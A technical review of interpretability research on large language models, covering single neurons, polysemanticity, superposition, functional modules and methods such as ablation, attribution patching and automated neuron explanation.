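# Single neurons, groups of neurons and functional modules in large language models

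## Neurons, features and modules: what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It learns its abilities in training instead of being programmed with them. Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out those mechanisms, usually starting by dividing the network into parts that a person can study.

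Researchers disagree about which parts of a model to study. Early researchers borrowed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the single nerve cell as the unit of structure and function, and looked for the meaning of each artificial neuron. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers turned to groups of neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world, although the models' designers did not build in this separation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the field gave up on single neurons too early. The two positions are compatible, because "groups,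 not single neurons" can mean two different things.

### How a transformer layer works

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. From then on every token position has its own running vector, which the literature calls the residual stream. Each layer computes two further vectors and adds both to the running one, a scheme that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

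new running vector = old running vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model rescales the running vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

The attention part consists of several heads. Each head takes information from the running vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of it to the current vector, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The hidden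 vector is typically four times as long as the running vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Feed-forward layers typically hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

Each entry of the hidden vector is one neuron. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the activation of neuron i as

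aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x̂).

Here x̂ is the running vector after normalisation, wᵢ is the list of input weights that the neuron learned in training, and the dot product wᵢ · x̂ measures how well the two line up. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity such as GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds

aᵢ vᵢ

to the running vector, where vᵢ is a second learned vector, the neuron's output vector. The output of the whole feed-forward layer is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, plus, in some models, constant bias terms.

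Suppose that for one neuron the dot product is 3 after the word "keys" and −3 after the word "key". GELU turns these into activations of about 3 and about 0, so the neuron adds about three times its output vector after "keys" and almost nothing after "key". If that output vector raises the logit of "are" relative to "is", the neuron helps the verb agree with its subject. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading of the formula, in which the input weights act as a key that matches a pattern in the text and the output vector acts as a value tied to the tokens that tend to follow the pattern.

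Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a gated version with two sets of input weights per neuron. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula, which for a single neuron comes to aᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x̂) × (uᵢ · x̂). The neuron still writes back aᵢ vᵢ. That paper also notes that "neuron" can mean one entry of any vector inside a network. Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for the entries that come out of the nonlinearity, and Han and colleagues likewise count only the hidden units of the feed-forward layers.

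Those entries are mathematically special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. If the network only multiplied by one matrix and then by another, one could rotate the hidden vector, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get exactly the same output, so no individual entry would mean anything in particular. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own, though training can still produce neurons that mix several things.

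### Two claims under one name

A neuron's activation is one coordinate of the hidden vector. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the subject being plural or the text being in French. Interpretability researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and they measure it by taking the dot product of the activations with that direction. A feature is a pattern over several neurons unless its direction lies along a single coordinate, in which case that neuron has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, there are more features than dimensions, and their directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to separate these overlapping features. Several directions together span a *subspace*.

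A *functional module* is a set of neurons, features or directions that serves one family of tasks, rather than representing one concept, and that an experimenter can damage with little effect on other tasks. A *circuit* is the set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour, such as choosing "are" after "keys". Researchers can trace the connections in a circuit because the running vector is a sum. Knittel and Pfister show that the input to a late neuron splits into one contribution from each earlier neuron, which depends on the earlier neuron's activation and on how well its output vector lines up with the late neuron's input weights. A module might contain many circuits, or the circuits for its tasks might share only some of their neurons.

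So the slogan about groups is either a claim about representation (one concept is a pattern over many neurons) or one about organisation (many neurons form a module for one kind of task). In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) insist on keeping the two claims separate.

A layer with two neurons and no nonlinearity could carry a quantity s that is necessary for grammar and a quantity t that is necessary for arithmetic. If neuron 1 has the value s + t and neuron 2 has the value s − t, both neurons respond to both quantities, and setting neuron 1 to zero damages both grammar and arithmetic. But half the sum of the two activations is s, and half their difference is t. Removing the direction for s makes grammar fail but leaves arithmetic intact. The layer is therefore modular even though its representation is spread over both neurons.

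A model might represent negation as a pattern over several hundred neurons and use that pattern in every task, including grammar, logic puzzles and stories. The concept would be as distributed as s and t were, but the pattern would not be a module, because damaging it would hurt every task. Conversely, a hundred neurons might each have one clear meaning, such as "the last digit is 5" or "carry a one", and together serve only arithmetic. They would form a module in which each concept has its own neuron.

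Polysemantic neurons are therefore not evidence for modules. Finding modules also doesn't count against single neurons being meaningful, so Han and colleagues and Arora and colleagues can both be right.

### What counts as evidence

The easiest test is to see what a unit responds to. An experimenter runs two kinds of text through the model and compares the unit's activations. A unit that responds more strongly to one kind is *selective* for it. Much of the work on modules, in brains and in models, has relied on selectivity, but it is only a proxy for what it means to be a module, and it fails in several ways.

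A unit can respond to something without the model using that response. Han and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Many neurons may react differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. A unit may also respond to the vocabulary of a problem rather than the kind of reasoning it requires. Problems about physics mention objects and materials, and problems about social life mention people and feelings, so a neuron that seems selective for social reasoning or sad stories may only track words for feelings.

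In *ablation*, the experimenter removes or replaces a unit's activation and checks what the model can no longer do. The simplest method is to set the activation to zero, but Arora and colleagues note that the unit may rarely take that value in normal use, in which case the rest of the network receives input unlike anything in its training. Mean ablation instead uses the unit's average activation over a dataset. Han and colleagues mainly use the value that the neuron takes on a slightly altered version of the same problem with a different correct answer. This keeps the activations realistic, but it leaves a neuron unchanged if it has the same value on both versions, as might a neuron that detects whether the text is an addition problem. The test therefore can't show whether the model needs that neuron.

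Even a clear result from one ablation can leave doubt about whether the removed neurons form a module. Suppose that removing a set of neurons P cuts a model's accuracy in arithmetic from 90% to 50% and in grammar only from 90% to 88%. P may be an arithmetic module, or arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill, so that any damage of that size would have had the same effect. Now suppose that removing another set, Q, cuts grammar to 50% and leaves arithmetic at 88%. Fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage to each of two parts harms a different task and spares the other, a *double dissociation*. Saha and colleagues call it the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience.

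Saha and colleagues also found that units can be selective for a task without producing a double dissociation when ablated. They trained recurrent networks, which process their input one time step after another, on eleven simple cognitive tasks. They then compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with a softplus nonlinearity, 74% of the units were specialised for one of the two tasks, judged by how much each unit's activity varied in each. Ablating these units produced a double dissociation, with a score of 0.59 on an index that counts collateral damage against selective damage. In networks with a tanh nonlinearity, 30% of the units met the same criterion for specialisation, but ablating them gave a score of 0.00. Someone who had measured only responses would have reported two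 small modules in the tanh networks, but ablation revealed no such modules among the neurons. Saha and colleagues did find a separation in these networks when they searched over directions instead. These networks are not language models, so the numbers do not carry over, but the two kinds of evidence can disagree in other networks too.

### Attribution patching

Ablating every neuron separately takes too much computation in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion cases for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single 1,024-token prompt. Each neuron at each token is a separate case and needs its own run of the model.

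The exact method is *activation patching*. The experimenter takes an original input and an altered one, records all activations on both, then runs one of them again with a single activation swapped for its value on the other, and measures the change in a score for the answer. The usual score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. *Attribution patching* estimates that change for all neurons at once, from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation. In the form that Han and colleagues use,

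attribution = (activation on the original input − activation on the altered input) × gradient of the answer score.

If a neuron has activation 2.0 on "The keys on the table" and 0.5 on "The key on the table", and the gradient is 0.4, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The estimated effect of moving this neuron alone from 0.5 to 2.0 is therefore a 0.6 increase in the score. If the score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", this increase multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 1.8. A second neuron, with activations of 6.0 and 1.0, differs far more between the two inputs, but its gradient of 0.01 gives it an attribution of only 0.05. The method thus filters out neurons that distinguish the inputs but have little effect on the score. A third neuron, with activation 3.0 on both inputs, has an attribution of 0 whatever its gradient.

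The method uses the gradient, which is the slope at one point, as if it were the slope of the whole step, so the estimate is off when the true curve bends. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true size on average. Underestimates are worse for anyone listing important neurons, because they leave important ones off the list. Kramár and colleagues describe two causes. First, the slope may be taken on a flat stretch of a nonlinearity, so the estimate is near zero even though the full step would leave that stretch. Second, a part's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the true total is 0.05, but overestimating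 the size of the indirect effect by 5% shrinks the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network reacts to the change, and much less to the nonlinearity of the part itself. The results are somewhat better for neurons than for attention heads. Correcting for curvature cut the error by 72% to 90% for heads, but by only 2% to 7% for activations taken after the nonlinearity. They take the small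 gain as a sign that the response to those activations is already close to linear.

Better estimates for individual neurons still would not show what a group does, because each attribution score concerns one neuron with all the others left unchanged. If two neurons can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing either may change nothing, while removing both makes the model fail the task. Adding their separate scores will not reveal this. Han and colleagues use the scores directly to measure how much the top-scoring neurons of two tasks overlap. Because the scores only approximate a neuron's causal role, they then check the result by ablating all of a task's top-scoring neurons at once and testing the model on other tasks.

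## The search for meaningful single neurons, up to 2021

Researchers argued about whether single units carry meaning long before large language models existed. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe two ways a network of simple units can represent things such as animals. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, while in a distributed one, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Neuroscientists nicknamed a local unit a "grandmother cell", after an imagined cell that stands for one's grandmother.

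Hinton and colleagues saw automatic generalisation as a big advantage of distributed patterns. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections of the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own unit, the gorilla unit's connections would not change. Hinton and colleagues called their scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They considered it compatible with specialised brain regions, because the distributed patterns could sit inside separate modules, for instance one for mental images and one for sentence structures.

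Someone who wires a network by hand can choose between the two schemes, but nobody makes that choice when a network is trained. Smolensky points out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that the training data specify inputs and outputs but not what the hidden units between them should compute. Researchers therefore had to look inside trained networks to find out which scheme training had produced.

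### A sentiment unit and two number units

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found the best-known early example. Their model was an LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM is a type of network, older than the transformer, that processes text one step at a time and keeps a running memory of one number per unit. They trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character. The training used no labels showing which reviews were positive.

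They then ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded all 4,096 values at the end of each, and fitted a simple classifier that adds up the units' values, each multiplied by a weight. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. On one set of film reviews, the classifier matched some earlier systems with at most a few dozen labelled examples, which suggested that few units mattered. Radford and colleagues inspected the weights and found one unit that tracked sentiment. On reviews from the film site IMDB, its values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

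The small gap shows that this one unit is enough for the classifier. Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in that unit. But the other 4,095 units might do nearly as well on their own, since a classifier gains little from a second copy of the same information.

Radford and colleagues also found that the unit influences the text the model writes as well as reflecting the text it reads. When they held the unit at +1, the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some of these also contained positive sentences. They suspect this is because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

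They could not say why the model had put sentiment in a single unit. One possible reason is that sentiment helps greatly to predict the rest of a review. Another is that an LSTM updates each unit's memory separately, which may favour representing a feature in one unit rather than a mixture of units, much as the nonlinearity does in a transformer's feed-forward layer. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to represent the sentiment of a review as exactly, so the result gives little reason to expect a sentiment neuron in every language model.

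Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, started from ablation instead. They took an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia, and tested whether it preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the subject is singular but the noun just before the verb is plural. They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero, one at a time. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently lowered accuracy on the harder sentences to near chance, which is 50%.

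| Sentence | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10% |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | drop under 10% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | drop under 10% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | drop under 10% | 54.0% |

Removing unit 776 worsens performance on sentences with plural subjects but not singular ones, and removing unit 988 has the opposite effect. The two units therefore show a double dissociation, even though both serve the same grammatical task.

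Lakretz and colleagues could also see how the units work, because an LSTM unit updates its memory c by a short formula:

new c = f × old c + i × candidate.

The "forget gate" f and the "input gate" i are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate is a value computed from the current word and the network's previous state. When the network reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the unit stores the number. Over the next words f stays near 1 and i near 0, so "cars" cannot overwrite the number stored at "boy". The input gate closes one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun carries the number. They also found that unit 1150 has strong connections to the two number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020)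 reports that the activity of unit 1150 followed the link between the main subject and its verb across various sentence constructions.

No single ablation reduced the model's accuracy on easy sentences like "the boy greets the guy", so the number of the subject had to be stored somewhere else as well. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict it from all the other units together. The classifier worked for a few words after the subject, but at "cars" it began to predict the number of that noun instead. The network therefore stored number in two single units for long distances and in a distributed pattern for short ones.

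### Reasons for doubt

Lakretz and colleagues had looked for important units and then asked what they responded to. Many other researchers worked the other way round, picking out units with striking responses and assuming that these were important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested that assumption in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer network for the large ImageNet collection. They scored each unit by

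selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class of image and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set the units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may mislead researchers.

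Morcos and colleagues' result covers only selectivity for whole classes, and they say it may not carry over to selectivity for features. A unit that detects curves has a clear meaning, but it would score low on their index because cats, cars and teapots all have curves. Ablating one unit at a time can also hide the importance of units that duplicate each other. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a 2018 replication that confirmed the results for single units, but in which selectivity looked beneficial when many units were removed together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes that benefit as mild. Ablation after training also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters in the first passes through the training data.

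Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, raised a different problem, which is that the interpretation of a neuron can depend on which texts the researcher uses. They ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words, and looked at the ten sentences in each that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, coats and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear but probably wrong explanation of the neuron.

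Neuron 221 was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. They also showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), so by this test the neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures.

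Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together in its space, with the four datasets in separate regions. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near each other and have something in common, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that were not there. Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance.

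The "neurons" in this experiment are the 768 entries of BERT's final output vector for a sentence, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. No nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so there was less reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and saw signs of the same illusion, but they did not test feed-forward neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that neurons which promote a particular next word may avoid the illusion, because their effect does not depend on the kind of text.

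 In that 2024 paper, the texts that activated such neurons most came from at least two different collections.

### The case for neurons in an image model

The most confident defence of single neurons came from research on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that features correspond to directions, and that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. In practice, the directions they studied were often single neurons. After what they describe as thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that the typical neuron is understandable.

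Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. The photographs that activated these neurons most contained curves. Such evidence can mislead, as with BERT's neuron 221, but they also had other evidence. When they adjusted an image by computer to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, a curve appeared. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation took over. The weights leading into the neurons assembled a curve from shorter pieces, and later neurons used the result to detect circles and spirals. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that some other, rarer kind of image might still activate the neurons.

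Olah and colleagues also reported polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argued that it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the images generated to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Researchers revisited this interpretation in 2026. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

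In their essay arguing for the study of single neurons, Olah and colleagues traced one case of mixing through the layers. A neuron in a middle layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no pure car neuron, and the car feature was spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. OpenAI, where they worked, and researchers at Google had already published "activation atlases", which map the space that many neurons represent jointly.

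### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the search to the feed-forward neurons of a language model, looking for those responsible for individual facts. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 such neurons per layer. In one example, the model has to complete "The capital of Ireland is __" with "Dublin".

To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value a in 20 steps, and at each step calculated the gradient of the probability of the right answer. The score is

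attribution = a × average gradient over the 20 steps.

This method works better than attribution patching when the response is curved, but it takes more computation. A neuron that handles grammar or a particular word in the prompt could still score highly, so Dai and colleagues worded each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the wordings.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09. The researchers adjusted their cutoff until the average number per fact fell between two and five, so the small number is not a discovery about BERT.

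Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect, so the attribution scores did identify neurons that affect the answer. But most of the right answer's probability remained without these neurons. For example, if the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, a 29% drop would leave it at about 0.43.

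Dai and colleagues then edited facts by changing the neurons' output vectors. From each vector they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one:

new v = v − old answer + 8 × new answer.

After this edit, the model changed its answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of the answers and never produced the intended one. This comparison doesn't establish that the chosen neurons had stored the fact. Adding a large multiple of the new answer's vector to the output vector of any neuron active on the prompt would push the model towards that answer, and most random neurons are probably close to inactive on a given prompt. Editing the highly active neurons from the earlier comparison would have been a harder test.

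They also tried to erase whole relations, this time by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the right words.

| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity on that relation | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
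| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 141.2% | 10.1% |

In each case the damage fell mainly on the intended relation, so the sets of 20 neurons behave somewhat like small modules, each serving one kind of fact. But Dai and colleagues reported a single average for all the other relations, which could hide serious damage to one closely related kind of fact, such as place of birth when they erased work location.

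## Superposition and learned features, 2022 to 2025

Olah and colleagues described superposition in 2020 but could not check directly whether their image network stored more features than it had neurons, because nobody has a full list of the features a real network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

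### A network with more features than dimensions

The input to their network is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to compress it into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original list from h:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

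Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. To recover the feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction and adds a bias bᵢ. The function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²,

summed over all features and all inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

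Elhage and colleagues first gave the network 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important features at right angles to each other and did not store the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network stored more than five in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five.

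The smallest example has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can store one feature and drop the other (W = [1, 0]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). With the second arrangement and no bias, an input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which match the input. But an input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and outputs of 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Storing both features therefore causes errors only when both are active at once. The average losses for two equally important features are below, assuming that a network that drops a feature always outputs that feature's average value.

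| How often each feature is active | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% of the time | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing both features is better when each is active less than about 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of sparsities and importances and found sharp boundaries between storing only the first feature, only the second, and both.

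The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If there are five features and each is active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and only 2% have more. Nearly all the loss then comes from inputs with at most one active feature. A single active feature can disturb the output for another only through the dot product of their directions. If that product is negative, the ReLU removes the error, and if it is small and positive, a slightly negative bias can remove it. Without the ReLU, both kinds of error remain, so storing more features than the network has dimensions never helps.

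### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five equally important features, two hidden dimensions and a 5% chance of each feature being active, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. The cosine of 72° is 0.31 and that of 144° is −0.81. Suppose all five vectors have length 1, the biases are zero, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

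1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, so the only errors left are 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias can remove these as well, but it also lowers the output for feature 1, so the network has to lengthen its vectors to compensate. With vectors of length 1.20 and biases of −0.45, an input of 1 gives an output of 1 and the neighbours stay at zero, but an input of 0.4 gives only 0.13. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned a slight negative bias, which removes part of the interference.

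The errors are much larger when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, then with unit vectors and no bias their outputs are only 0.19 each, while the output for feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, is 0.62. These errors add little to the average loss because such inputs are rare. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. The network dropped that feature when they made it rare enough, and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

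However one turns the pentagon, each of the two hidden numbers responds to at least four of the five features. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic units. To measure how much space each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. In the pentagon this comes to 1 / (1 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.10) = 2/5, so five features share two dimensions equally. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions. Many features had 1/2, which corresponds to an opposite pair, and others had 2/3 (a triangle), 3/4 (a tetrahedron) or 2/5.

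Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this neat geometry was peculiar to the toy model, and said it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the toy model with all features equally important and finds that the network can still drop some of them. It distinguishes three regimes, in which the network stores no more features than it has dimensions, stores more than that but still drops some, or stores them all.

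The toy model shows that superposition can make units polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons in a language model do not prove that the model uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways such neurons can arise. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. The two neurons that carried s + t and s − t in the earlier example are polysemantic in this way, since they store only two features in two dimensions.

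### Signs of superposition in language models

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested what happens if one makes superposition harder. They replaced the nonlinearity in the feed-forward layers with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value:

SoLU(a) = a × softmax(a).

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, SoLU outputs about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 4, each output is 1. A feature therefore keeps most of its strength if it is concentrated in one neuron, but loses most of it if it is spread over several.

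The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, with and without SoLU, and drew 60 neurons from each model. Evaluators, including some of the researchers, read text snippets that strongly activated each neuron. They did not know which model the neuron came from. They quickly formed a hypothesis about the neuron's meaning for 35% of the neurons from the ordinary models and 60% of those from the SoLU models.

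But with SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition is useful to a model. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU, but normalisation can enlarge the small activations that SoLU has just suppressed. They suspected that some features were still in superposition in those small activations, and that SoLU made some features clear while hiding others.

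Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven ordinary models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 features, such as the text being French or a word being a verb, they trained a classifier to detect the feature from at most k neurons in a layer. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature, but if it needs several neurons, the feature is probably spread over them.

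They found both cases, in different parts of the models. In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences, and the models represented a compound such as "social security" by a combination of such neurons. Word sequences far outnumber the neurons in a layer, and each sequence is rare. The toy model stores features in superposition under these conditions. The first quarter of the layers also had the large weights and negative biases that superposition produces in toy models. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one broad property of the text, such as being Python code.

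On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and many did not change in any clear way.

A neuron that classifies a feature well may still have more than one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that represents politicians. If the dataset contrasts politicians' names only with random words, a neuron that responds to all people will classify them well. If it contrasts them only with other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will do so too. They concluded that researchers could not use existing methods to determine whether any neuron had a single meaning.

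### Automatic explanations of every neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to interpret all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with its activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

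*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of only 0.15. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, said that over 1,000 neurons had scored at least 0.8 but that most of these were "not very interesting". Scores were lower for later layers and larger models. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people, so a low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 missed it.

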